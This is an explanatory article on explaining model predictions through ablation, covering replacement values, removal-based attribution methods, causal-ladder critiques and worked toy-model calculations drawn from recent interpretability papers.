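# Explaining a model's predictions by re-running it with components dropped, frozen or pruned

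## What it means to explain a prediction by running the model again

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. These operations use numbers called *weights*, which training repeatedly adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The output may be a score for "this email is spam", or a probability for every word that could come next in a sentence. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect each weight, but a large language model has billions of them and none is labeled, so inspection alone seldom explains why the model produced a particular output.

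One way to explain a model's prediction is to run the model again on the same input with part of the computation removed or held fixed, and measure how much the output changes. If removing a part turns a firm yes into a no, that part mattered to the prediction, at least under that way of removing it. Earlier versions of this method changed the input. Leo Breiman's permutation test of 2001 scrambles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse the model predicts, and by 2014 computer-vision researchers were covering patches of images with grey squares. *Mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's inner workings, now applies the same idea to the network's own parts. The main alternative, gradient-based attribution, estimates such changes from derivatives without removing anything.

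### Forward passes and interventions

A *forward pass* is one computation of an output from an input. The *intact run* is the forward pass with nothing altered, and it is the baseline for every later measurement. A *component* is any part of the model that an experimenter can alter separately. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) does not fix the size of a component, which can be a single neuron, an entire layer or a subnetwork.

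An *intervention* overwrites a component's value partway through a forward pass, and the program then uses the new value to compute everything downstream. *Dropping* (or *ablating*) a component means overwriting its value with a *replacement value* that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or an average over many inputs. *Freezing* a component means holding it at its value from the intact run while something else changes. *Pruning* means dropping everything outside a chosen set of components to see whether that set can perform the task on its own.

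The *prediction change* is the intact output minus the output of the altered run. If removing a neuron lowers a score from 5 to 3, the prediction change is 2, and the neuron was raising the score. How large the change looks depends on the unit. In a yes/no model that converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a fall in score from 10 to 6 lowers the probability of "yes" only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, so the same intervention looks large in score and negligible in probability. With *loss*, a measure of how wrong the output is, the sign also flips, because dropping a useful component raises the loss and makes the prediction change negative.

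### A model small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too big for anyone to follow these operations with a pencil. A toy model with three rules is not. Each rule fires with a strength that depends on how well the input matches its condition, and each casts a vote that training has fixed. For one particular input the numbers are these:

| Rule | Strength | Vote | Strength × vote |
|---|---|---|---|
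| A | 0.6 | +2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | +2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |

The output is the strength-weighted average of the votes:

(1.2 + 0.6 − 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 1.4 / 1.0 = **1.4**

A positive output means "yes", so the model answers yes. The products in the last column are terms in a sum. We can't tell from them alone what the model would output with a rule missing, because removing the rule may also change the divisor.

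### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running total, the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back, but the stream itself does no processing.

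*Attention heads* move information between positions, so that a head working at the last word can fetch something from an earlier one. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the total. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then transforms each position separately. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Before either kind of component reads the stream, *normalisation* rescales the vector to a standard size. With x for the stream as it enters a layer, the common design, as *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) sets it out, is:

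x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

The model normalises the last layer's output once more, then multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, dropping a head is easy to define. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes one such intervention, which replaces the contributions of selected heads with zeros, all in one forward pass, and leaves the rest of the model running. Normalisation complicates this slightly because its scale factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one contribution changes the scaling of all the others, much as the loss of a rule can change the divisor in the three-rule model. Elhage and colleagues ignored normalisation in their toy transformers because it can merge into neighbouring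 weights "up to a variable scaling", but that variable scaling complicates re-running a model with a part missing.

### Three choices behind every removal

Long before most of the work on heads and MLPs, researchers were removing pieces of the *input* in many different ways. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gathers 26 of these methods under one definition. A *removal-based explanation* quantifies the impact of removing groups of features from a model, where a feature is one piece of the input, such as a pixel or a patient's age. Three choices specify each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises each feature's influence. These choices are independent, and the paper recombines them to create more than 60 new methods.

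Most models cannot run with an input missing (one that expects an age must get some number), so explanation methods need a convention for removing a feature. Some methods supply zero, others average the model's output over values from the rest of the dataset, and a few train a new model that never sees the feature. Covert and colleagues count a feature as removed only if the output does not depend on its original value at all. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test because a blurred mountain is still visible as a large smudge. One version of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple additive model to many altered runs, also fails. For a categorical feature in a table, it draws a replacement from every value *except* the true one, so the choice of replacement still depends on the true value.

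The behaviour under study may be the prediction for one input, the loss on that input, the loss over a whole dataset, or the gap between the full prediction and the partial one. These can give different results for the same feature. For example, a word that pushes a classifier towards the wrong label has a large influence on the prediction, but it raises the loss.

For the summary, let D be the set of all features and u(S) the measured behaviour when only the features in S are present. The simplest score for feature i removes it alone:

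aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i)

When u is the model's output, this is the prediction change. The reverse procedure adds the one feature to the empty set, giving u({i}) − u(∅). The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages the effect of adding feature i over every order in which the features could be added, so it captures interactions that single removals miss. Removing features one at a time takes one altered run per feature, whereas an exact Shapley value requires u for all 2ᵈ subsets of d features, or 1,048,576 subsets for twenty features. (The three-rule model has only eight, but if dropping a rule means setting its strength to zero, the empty subset needs a convention, because a weighted average of no votes is undefined.) Other methods return a set of features instead of scores, such as the smallest group that keeps u above some threshold.

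Five of the 26 methods show how the choices combine:

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction for one input | Remove one feature or patch at a time |
| Permutation test | Values from other rows of the data | Loss over the dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Average over values from other rows | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |
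| Feature ablation (LOCO) | A new model for each missing feature | Loss over the dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
| L2X | A stand-in model that imitates the original on partial inputs | Gap between full and partial prediction | Best subset of a fixed size |

The last two methods go beyond re-running a model. Feature ablation compares two separately trained models, and the one trained without the feature may have learned to rely on other features. The difference between the models is good evidence of how useful the feature is for the task, but weaker evidence of how the original model used it.

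### From input features to internal components

All 26 methods remove input features, but the logic of removal isn't limited to inputs. Covert and colleagues point out that feature removal can explain any function that accommodates missing inputs. The later layers of a network are such a function, with the values from the earlier layers as its inputs.

Zhang and colleagues classify methods that perturb components as "fundamentally similar" to those that perturb features. Many techniques have a version for each. Shapley values can be computed for inputs or for neurons, and LIME, which works on inputs, has a counterpart for components called COAR. COAR illustrates the three choices. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes a method that ablates a random 5 or 10 per cent of an image model's components at a time by setting weights to zero, where a component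 is a convolutional filter or one row of a weight matrix. The method records the margin by which the correct class leads. From many such runs it learns a score for each component, and the scores are tested by how well they predict the effect of ablating new combinations.

The choices matter as much inside the network as at the input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on image models, lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the decisions that change the outcome of an internal ablation and that papers often leave implicit. Removing a component such as an attention head also changes what later components compute, whereas removing a pixel leaves the other pixels unchanged. The experimenter has to decide whether to allow those later changes.

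### What "counterfactual" means here

Covert and colleagues trace removal back to John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, which compares a case where some circumstance is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. Psychologists call this a *subtractive counterfactual*, as in asking whether a car would have crashed without the ice on the road. Removing a component changes the model while keeping the input the same.

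The phrase *counterfactual explanation* usually refers to changing the input while leaving the model intact. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper about automated decisions and European data-protection law, introduced it for statements of the form "if these variables had had other values, and all else had stayed constant, the model would have returned a different score". Ideally, the statement changes the values as little as possible. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, still use the term for the smallest change to the input that produces a desired prediction. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that £3,000 more in income would have brought approval. For the three-rule model, a counterfactual explanation would identify the nearest input whose output is no longer positive, while a removal experiment keeps the input and takes out a rule.

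The word "counterfactual" can also describe a prompt in *activation patching*, an intervention that copies a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), for example, calls the second input "corrupted (or counterfactual)".

### Interventional claims told as counterfactuals

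Explanation also has a stricter sense, by which much of the field's language is too strong. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to claims about the insides of language models, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. *Association* comes from watching the model run. If a layer's internal values predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. *Intervention* comes from overwriting the values. If refusals then become rarer, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt. A *counterfactual* claim is about one past run, for example that a different internal value would have made the model refuse a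 prompt it complied with.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate Pearl's three-step recipe for a counterfactual with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what the model would have answered if layer 5 had held the values it holds for "The Colosseum is in". The first step is to infer from the observed run the background factors that produced it. The second is to set layer 5 to the Colosseum values, and the third is to compute forward with the background factors held fixed. Ordinary patching performs only the second step. They argue that it lacks the causal model the other two require, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are therefore interventional claims "narrated counterfactually".

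In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method behind them supports. That figure depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, and the researchers concede that such verbs may reflect the habits of the discipline. The study is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of false findings. Loose wording also appears in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which says that activation patching permits "definitive causal claims".

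The boundaries between the ladder's rungs are not entirely settled either. Joshi and colleagues classify SHAP and LIME as association because neither intervenes on the process that generated the data. But their table counts changing a prompt as an intervention, and both methods run the model on changed inputs.

How much the argument weakens a removal experiment depends on what the experimenter claims. In a forward pass without random draws, the input and the weights determine everything and the experimenter can hold both fixed, so there are no hidden background factors. Running the three-rule model on the same input without rule C therefore establishes what that model would have output, provided the claim specifies what replaced the rule and what stayed fixed. Joshi and colleagues seem close to granting this. Their formula for necessity compares the output for one input with and without a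 component, which is a single ablation, and they find no account of what the experimenter holds fixed. They also leave open the question of when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers. The argument is stronger against a claim such as "layer 5 encodes location". Location is the researcher's concept rather than one of the numbers in the forward pass, and overwriting those numbers does not by itself show that the concept correctly describes them.

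## Dropping one rule, neuron or connection and reading the change

The simplest removal experiment drops one component and lets the rest of the model react. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the input and save ("cache") the output and the internal values. This is the intact run.
2. Choose a component.
3. Start the forward pass again and overwrite that component's value with the replacement value.
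4. Recompute everything downstream from the new value.
5. Subtract the new output from the saved one.

The experimenter then restores the component before dropping the next, so that every drop is compared with the same baseline. Testing n components one at a time takes n + 1 forward passes per input. Dropping a head in layer 20 does not affect layers 1 to 19, so the program can reuse their saved values instead of recomputing them.

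### The three rules, dropped one at a time

In the three-rule model, dropping a rule means setting its strength to zero and retaking the average over the other two:

| Dropped rule | Calculation | New output | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | (1.2 − 0.4) / 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| C | (1.2 + 0.6) / 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

Rule C's change is negative because its vote of −4 lowers the average. Dropping C raises the output from 1.4 to 2.0, so the change is 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6. A negative change doesn't mean the rule is faulty. If the correct answer for this input were "no", C would be the only rule moving the output toward it.

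The changes also differ from the products of strength and vote (1.2, 0.6 and −0.4), because removing a rule shrinks the divisor as well. For a rule with strength s and vote v, in a model whose strengths add up to 1 and whose output is y, a little algebra gives:

prediction change = s(v − y) / (1 − s)

So the sign of the change depends on whether the rule's vote is above or below the current average, not on whether the vote is positive. A rule voting +1 favours "yes", but removing it from a model that outputs 1.4 would raise the output. The three changes add up to 0.56, not 1.4, so they are not shares of the output.

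### Which output to read

The table above reads the change in the score. The same three drops look different in other units. Here the loss is the usual logarithmic one, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, taken to be "yes":

| Dropped rule | Score | Probability of "yes" | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.180 | −0.254 | still yes |
| B | 0.26 | 0.044 | −0.056 | still yes |
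| C | −0.6 | −0.079 | 0.093 | still yes |

Counting only flipped decisions would suggest that none of the rules matters. The other three columns agree on the order of size (A, then C, then B), but only by coincidence. The curve that turns scores into probabilities flattens out near 1, so raising the score here changes the probability less than lowering it by the same amount. Removing C raises the score by 0.6 and the probability by 0.079. A component whose removal lowered the score by 0.5 would lower the probability by 0.091, so it would rank behind C by score but ahead of C by probability.

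The same problem arises in transformers. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of attention-head experiments, Kadem and Zheng (2026) report that ranking the same heads by accuracy, perplexity and loss gives contradictory results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the two must rank the heads identically on the same text. The disagreement therefore probably comes from accuracy.

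Components can also look unimportant because the model was already close to guessing before they were dropped. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, zeroed the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one general-purpose and one with extra medical training. When the task was to pick the right definition of a medical term from five, dropping the 20 top-ranked components reduced both versions to guessing. When the task was to judge whether a term was jargon, dropping the top-ranked components had little more effect than dropping random ones. Keng and Sun infer that this second ability is spread over many components. They may be right, but the general-purpose version scored only 58.8 per cent on the jargon task with nothing dropped, and guessing scores 50, so it had little accuracy to lose. In the medical version, accuracy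 on that task rose when they dropped the components ranked highest in the general-purpose version. Like rule C when the correct answer is "yes", those components had pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

### One input or an average over many

A prediction change is measured on a single input. Most papers instead report an average over a dataset, which measures how much the component matters in general rather than for one prediction.

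The choice between measuring changes in score and changes in probability matters more when the changes are averaged over inputs. Suppose a model gives two inputs the scores 10 and 1. Dropping neuron X lowers the 10 to 6, dropping neuron Y lowers the 1 to −1, and neither affects the other score. Dropping X lowers the average score by 2, twice as much as dropping Y. But dropping Y lowers the average probability by 0.23, nearly 200 times the 0.0012 from dropping X, and is the only change that flips a decision.

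Averages can also hide a component's effect. If dropping the component raises the score by 0.6 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.6 on the rest, the average change is zero, so the experimenter has to average the absolute changes to detect the effect. A neuron that determines the prediction in every case of a rare kind also has a small average effect, because such cases are rare. The result also depends on the dataset, as Kadem and Zheng note that heads essential on one dataset turn out to be redundant on another.

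The average change across inputs is the right quantity for deciding which heads to delete from a model so that it takes less compute to run. But explaining why the model gave a particular answer requires the change for that input, and a high average only suggests that the component is worth checking.

### Dropping with and without retraining

An experimenter can also retrain the model after dropping a component, so the rest of the model can compensate for the loss. In the three-rule model, dropping A without retraining changes the output by 0.9. If retraining then raised B's vote from +2 to +3.2, the output would be (0.96 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 1.4, the same as before A was dropped. The prediction change would be zero, although the original model relied on A more than on any other rule.

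*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) uses the retrained version to study how people choose between two lotteries. Its model is structured much like the three-rule example and predicts how often people pick the left lottery. Each of twelve fixed rules recommends left or right, or abstains when it can't separate the two. For instance, one rule picks the lottery with the better worst outcome, and another always picks left. A trained *gate* weights each rule according to features of the lotteries, such as the gap between their average payoffs. The prediction is the total weight of the rules that recommend left, divided by the total weight of the rules that don't abstain.

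To test a rule f, Seror deletes it, retrains the gate on the remaining eleven, and computes an *ablation index*:

φ(f) = (error without f − error with all rules) / error with all rules

The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual choice frequencies on lottery pairs held out from training. Seror averages it over 50 random splits of 9,831 pairs. A positive index means predictions got worse.

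By this index, the most important rule carries only 3.9 per cent of the gate's weight on average, partly because it abstains on more than half of the pairs, yet removing it raises the error by 5.3 per cent. This rule compares the best and worst outcomes of one lottery with those of the other, and decides by the comparison with the second-sharpest contrast. The rule that decides by the sharpest contrast carries 9.3 per cent of the weight, and removing it raises the error by 4.7 per cent. A rule based on regret carries 7.2 per cent, but removing it raises the error by only 1.2 per cent, so the other rules can mostly stand in for it. A rule's weight in the intact model is evidently a poor guide to how much the error would rise without it.

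Removing the rule that compares the midpoints between best and worst outcomes lowers the error by 0.3 per cent, so its index is slightly negative. The range across splits includes zero, so this may be noise, though Seror attributes it to dropping a near-duplicate. The index ranks the rules less consistently across splits than the weights do, with an average rank correlation between splits of 0.44, against 0.93 for the weights. The two contrast rules clearly rank highest, but the order of the rest is uncertain.

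φ measures how replaceable a rule is. On the training data, a well-trained new gate can't do worse than the old gate with the rule removed, because the old settings are still available to it. φ therefore tends to be lower than it would be if the rule were dropped and the old gate kept, and it shares LOCO's weakness as evidence about the original model.

### Connections in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network

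In an ordinary network, a connection between two neurons multiplies the value passing along it by a weight. A *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* (KAN) puts a learned curve on each connection instead. Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, trains models that forecast time series such as weather measurements by adding a KAN's correction to a simple linear forecast. Each connection in the KAN computes:

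φ(z) = w · SiLU(z) + spline(z)

SiLU is a fixed smooth curve, and the spline is a flexible one made of cubic pieces whose shape comes from training. Anyone can plot φ, which is why many people call KANs inherently interpretable. Mysore objects that nobody can tell from the plot whether the forecast depends on that connection. A later layer may suppress it, for example. The way to find out is to remove it, and Mysore defines three removals:

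- **Zero:** the connection outputs 0.
- **Mean:** the connection outputs its average value, which keeps the later layers closer to values they normally receive.
- **Spline removal:** the connection keeps w · SiLU(z) and loses only the spline.

Spline removal tests whether the curve that people inspect affects the predictions. It has no counterpart in an ordinary network, whose connections have no curves to remove. On the weather data, zeroing the 20 top-ranked connections in one branch of the KAN raised the squared error by 0.000091, and removing only their splines raised it by 0.000038, or 41 per cent as much. On a dataset of electricity-transformer readings the ratio was 6 per cent, but this means little because the model barely uses its KAN there and deletions change the error by no more than noise.

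To check a whole ranking, Mysore draws *deletion curves*, which rank the connections by some measure of importance, delete the top k, and plot the error as k grows. Deleting k random connections and deleting the bottom k give two comparison curves. If the ranking is good, the top-k curve rises fastest. Mysore ranks each connection by the difference between the highest and lowest points of that connection's own curve. On the weather data, deleting the top 50 raised the error by 0.00022, while deleting 50 at random had no measurable effect. After Mysore randomised all of the KAN's weights, deleting the top 50 had no effect either, as expected if the ranking reflects something the network learned.

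The ranking is therefore better than chance, but the effects are tiny. Removing the top 50 connections raises the error by 0.00022, or 0.15 per cent. That is about 2 per cent of the increase from removing the entire KAN, which raises the error by 6.9 per cent. The top 1,000 connections account for 20 per cent of that increase and the top 5,000 for 35 per cent. Individual connections have almost no effect, and of the three that Mysore reports dropping separately, one slightly *improved* the forecast when zeroed. On a dataset of physiological signals, the effect of deleting top-ranked connections was not statistically significant across three training runs. Because the KAN's correction is spread across so many connections, a plot of one connection's curve explains very little of any forecast, even if the connection is top-ranked.

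### Neurons, and testing them in groups

Dropping neurons one at a time takes a lot of compute in a language model. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which searches for neurons whose removal changes a model's behaviour, then fits a readable rule describing when the change occurs. A neuron here is one number in the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, has 43,008 of them (1,536 in each of 28 layers).

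In MechaRule's main example, the model has to complete arithmetic prompts such as "17 + 25 =", with whole numbers up to 299. MechaRule replaces a neuron's value with its average over 256 prompts, but only while the model writes its answer. The model reads the prompt with the neuron intact, so the search can miss neurons that matter only for reading the numbers. The researchers take prompts that the model answers correctly, split them by a simple condition, such as whether the first number is divisible by 3, and measure the share of answers that turn wrong in each group. The larger share is the neuron's *strength*. They call a neuron an *agonist* if its strength is at least 0.2.

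Testing neurons in groups takes fewer runs because one test that shows no effect rules out many neurons. Suppose that only one neuron out of 1,024 matters. Dropping all 1,024 together makes some answers wrong, so the next step is to drop each half separately. Dropping one of the halves has no effect, which rules out 512 neurons. The search then splits the other half and repeats. After ten splits, one neuron is left, and the search has taken 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 tests instead of 1,024.

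With k agonists among N neurons, the search has to follow up to k branches. Getting down to k separate groups takes about 2k tests. Each branch then needs two tests at each of the remaining log₂(N/k) levels. The total is roughly 2k log₂(N/k) + 2k, or O(k log(N/k) + k) ignoring constant factors. For 38 agonists among 43,008 neurons, this comes to about 850 tests, or 2 per cent of the number an exhaustive search needs. An exhaustive search of Qwen2-1.5B found 38 agonists, and the group search used 2.63 per cent as many tests.

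MechaRule tests each group on at most 64 prompts from each side of the division, so a group can look harmless by chance. To allow for this, it discards a group only if the upper confidence bound on its flip rate, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the count, is below 0.2. With 64 prompts per side, it discards a group that causes six flips but keeps one that causes seven. The same rule applies to single neurons, so a neuron that spoils 7 answers out of 64 is kept even though its measured rate, 11 per cent, is below the threshold.

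Sovrano and colleagues prove that with high probability this pruning never loses an agonist, provided any group containing an agonist is itself above the threshold. This is a substantial assumption. In the three-rule model, suppose the answer is "yes" only for outputs above 1. Dropping A alone gives 0.5 and flips the answer, but dropping A and C together leaves only B, whose vote is +2, so the answer stays "yes". A group test on A and C would rule out both, and the search would never find A. The estimate of the number of tests also assumes that groups without an agonist stay below the threshold. If many weak neurons add up to a strong group, the search takes longer but loses no agonists.

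The proof also requires a strict limit on the total chance of error over all the tests. The researchers found that limit too conservative to be useful and ran a looser version, so the evidence that the search works comes from comparing it with exhaustive ablation. For arithmetic, the table gives the number of agonists that the group search recovered out of those that exhaustive ablation found:

| Model | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers turned right |
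|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 120 of 160 | 11 of 168 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 38 of 38 | 3 of 23 |
| GPT-J-6B | 298 of 398 | 10 of 16 |

Over all the completed comparisons, which include a second task about prompts that get past a model's safety training, the search recovered 129 of the 133 agonists with a strength of at least 0.5, or 97.0 per cent. It did so with 2.14 per cent of the work of an exhaustive search. It recovered 66.0 per cent of all agonists. The four strong agonists it missed were all neurons whose removal turns wrong arithmetic answers right. MechaRule is thus an efficient way to find the neurons that a model most depends on for its correct answers, but it is unreliable for finding those that cause its mistakes.

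The assumption about groups holds best where a few neurons dominate. In an early layer of Qwen2-7B, dropping a group of 475 neurons left almost no correct answers, and dropping just one of them did nearly as much damage. But the model might need such a neuron to write any sensible answer, not just to do arithmetic. The main evidence offered against this is that only 9 neurons appear in both the list of 135 for arithmetic and the list of 120 for the safety task. This shows that most of the listed neurons are specific to one task, but not that the ones whose removal does the most damage are.

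MechaRule then fits a rule to each neuron on its list, predicting which prompts will flip when that neuron is dropped. The rules combine conditions such as "the result is between 175 and 200". Across both tasks and all three models, 399 of the 1,749 neurons had a rule whose predictions correlated at 0.70 or higher with the actual flips on held-out cases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For arithmetic alone, 241 of 485 neurons reached that level: 114 of 135 in Qwen2-7B, 12 of 40 in Qwen2-1.5B and 115 of 310 in GPT-J, which gets only 2 per cent of the sums right.

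Dropping any of the other 1,350 neurons has an effect, but no rule predicts well enough when that effect occurs. Even a good rule describes the effect of removing a neuron, not what the neuron computes. If dropping a neuron spoils the answers between 175 and 200, the neuron may help produce those answers, or the replacement value may happen to disrupt them.

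## What to put in place of a dropped component

Dropping a component means replacing its value with another number, because later steps in the forward pass need a number to calculate with. "The model without this neuron" is therefore undefined until the experimenter chooses the replacement. Each choice produces a different altered model, and usually a different change in the prediction.

So far, dropping rule A has meant setting its strength to zero, which takes the output of the three-rule model from 1.4 to 0.5. Suppose that A's strength averages 0.2 over many inputs, and the experimenter uses that average instead:

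(0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4) / (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.6 / 0.6 = **1.0**

The prediction now changes by 0.4, compared with 0.9 when A was set to zero. Both figures are correct. A has zero strength on an input that doesn't match its condition at all, so 0.9 is the effect of A firing as it did rather than not firing. The 0.4 is the effect of A firing as it did rather than at its usual strength.

### Five common replacement values

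In this section, c(x) is the component's value on input x, f(x) is the intact model's output, and f(x; a) is the output after overwriting the component's value with a. X is an input drawn at random from some dataset, E is the average over such draws, and L is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from the intact model's output.

| Method | Replacement value | Depends on x? |
|---|---|---|
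| Zero ablation | 0 | No |
| Mean ablation | E[c(X)] | No |
| Resample ablation | c(X′), with X′ another input drawn at random | No |
| Counterfactual ablation | c(π(x)), with π(x) an edited copy of x | Yes |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant a that minimises E[L(f(X; a), f(X))] | No |

One argument for replacing a component's output with zeros is that this is equivalent to deleting the component from the model, since every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). Using the mean output instead is equivalent to swapping the component for a constant.

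Zeroing a component's output can do more than remove information. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero "an arbitrary value to the model", since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input, the later layers have been trained on a residual stream that contains that vector. Zeroing the head then disturbs those layers, even though the head's output never distinguished one input from another.

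The choice between zeros and means matters more when a component's average value is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced the values of the 1 per cent of units most responsive to a grammatical contrast, once with zeros and once with means. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average values are close to zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. GPT-2 is one of the models researchers most often use to test these methods.

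The mean may be a value that the component never takes. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, which the later layers have never received from it. The mean is the best constant replacement if everything downstream is linear and the loss is squared error, but in a nonlinear model it can be arbitrarily bad. Resampling always uses a value that the component does take, but that value comes from another input, and the result varies from draw to draw.

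Replacing a component's output with its mean can also preserve information that the replacement was meant to remove. Experimenters usually compute a separate mean for each token position, so if only one prompt in the dataset has a twentieth token, the mean at position 20 is that prompt's own value. The usual remedy is to compute a single mean over all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

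Counterfactual ablation removes less than the other methods. The edited copy keeps most of the original text and changes only what the task depends on, such as the names in a sentence, so the replacement value still fits the rest of the run. Somebody has to design a suitable edit for each task, and some tasks have no obvious one. Because the copy shares words with the original, the replacement may also carry useful information about x.

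### Deleting information and inserting false information

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. *Deletion* removes the information the component provided about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information. The new value may fit a different input and move the output towards the answer for that one, or it may conflict with the other components and produce internal states that never occurred in training. Experimenters who want to know how important a component is are trying to measure only the effect of deletion.

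In their example, two inputs, x and x′, have different labels, and the model tells them apart entirely by one component. If that information were missing, a sensible output would be 50 per cent for each label, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Copying the component's value from x′ into the run on x instead makes the model give the wrong label with probability 1, so the loss is infinite, even though the copied value is a normal one that the component takes on x′.

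Li and Janson therefore look for the best performance the model could have had without the component's information. Their *ablation loss gap* is the average loss of the altered model, measured against the intact model's own predictions. Let g(a) be this gap when the replacement is the constant a:

g(a) = E[L(f(X; a), f(X))]

The proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap takes three steps:

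1. Take any replacement R that is independent of the input. R may be random, as in resampling.
2. Whenever R happens to equal a, the average loss is g(a), because independence means that the value of R gives no hint about which input is running. The overall gap is therefore the average of g(R).
3. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, and the smallest value g can take is g(a*).

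The three-rule model shows this with numbers. Suppose the dataset consists of the original input and two others on which B and C have the same strengths but A has none. A's average strength is then 0.2, as before, and the intact outputs are 1.4, 0.5 and 0.5. With squared error as the loss:

| Replacement for A's strength | New output | Prediction change, original input | Loss gap, all three inputs |
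|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Mean (0.2) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Resample (0.6 a third of the time, otherwise 0) | 1.4 or 0.5 | 0.6 on average | 0.36 |
| Optimal (0.1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

A strength of 0.1 is optimal because it gives an output of 0.8, the average of the three intact outputs. The resample gap is the average described in step 2. Since g(0.6) is 0.54 and g(0) is 0.27, the gap is (1/3 × 0.54) + (2/3 × 0.27) = 0.36.

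The guarantee covers the average over the dataset, not each prediction. On the original input, the mean disturbs the output less than the optimal constant does. Fitting the constant to that single input doesn't help, because the best constant would be the component's own value and the gap would be zero. Explaining one prediction therefore requires fitting the constant on a wider dataset, and the choice of dataset affects the explanation.

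Li and Janson attribute any excess over the optimal gap entirely to spoofing, since a better constant was available that revealed no more about the input. This follows from their definitions, but it makes "spoofing" very broad. A constant can preserve whatever all the inputs have in common, even though it can't reveal which input the model is processing. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt in the dataset, its optimal gap is zero, even if the model can't do the task without that vector. Optimal ablation therefore measures only how much the model relies on a component to tell the inputs in the dataset apart.

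### The indirect-object task

The standard test case for these methods is *indirect object identification*. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and must complete it with "John", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does this reliably, and researchers have studied very closely how it does so.

Li and Janson dropped each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn, using every method in the first table above. For the counterfactual copies, they swapped the names for other random names. No formula gives the optimal constants, so they started from the means and adjusted them by gradient descent. The second column gives the optimal gap as a percentage of the gap under each method, for the median component:

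| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, a better constant would have removed between two-thirds and almost nine-tenths of the gap under the three usual methods. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation produces the ranking closest to counterfactual ablation's, without needing edited prompts.

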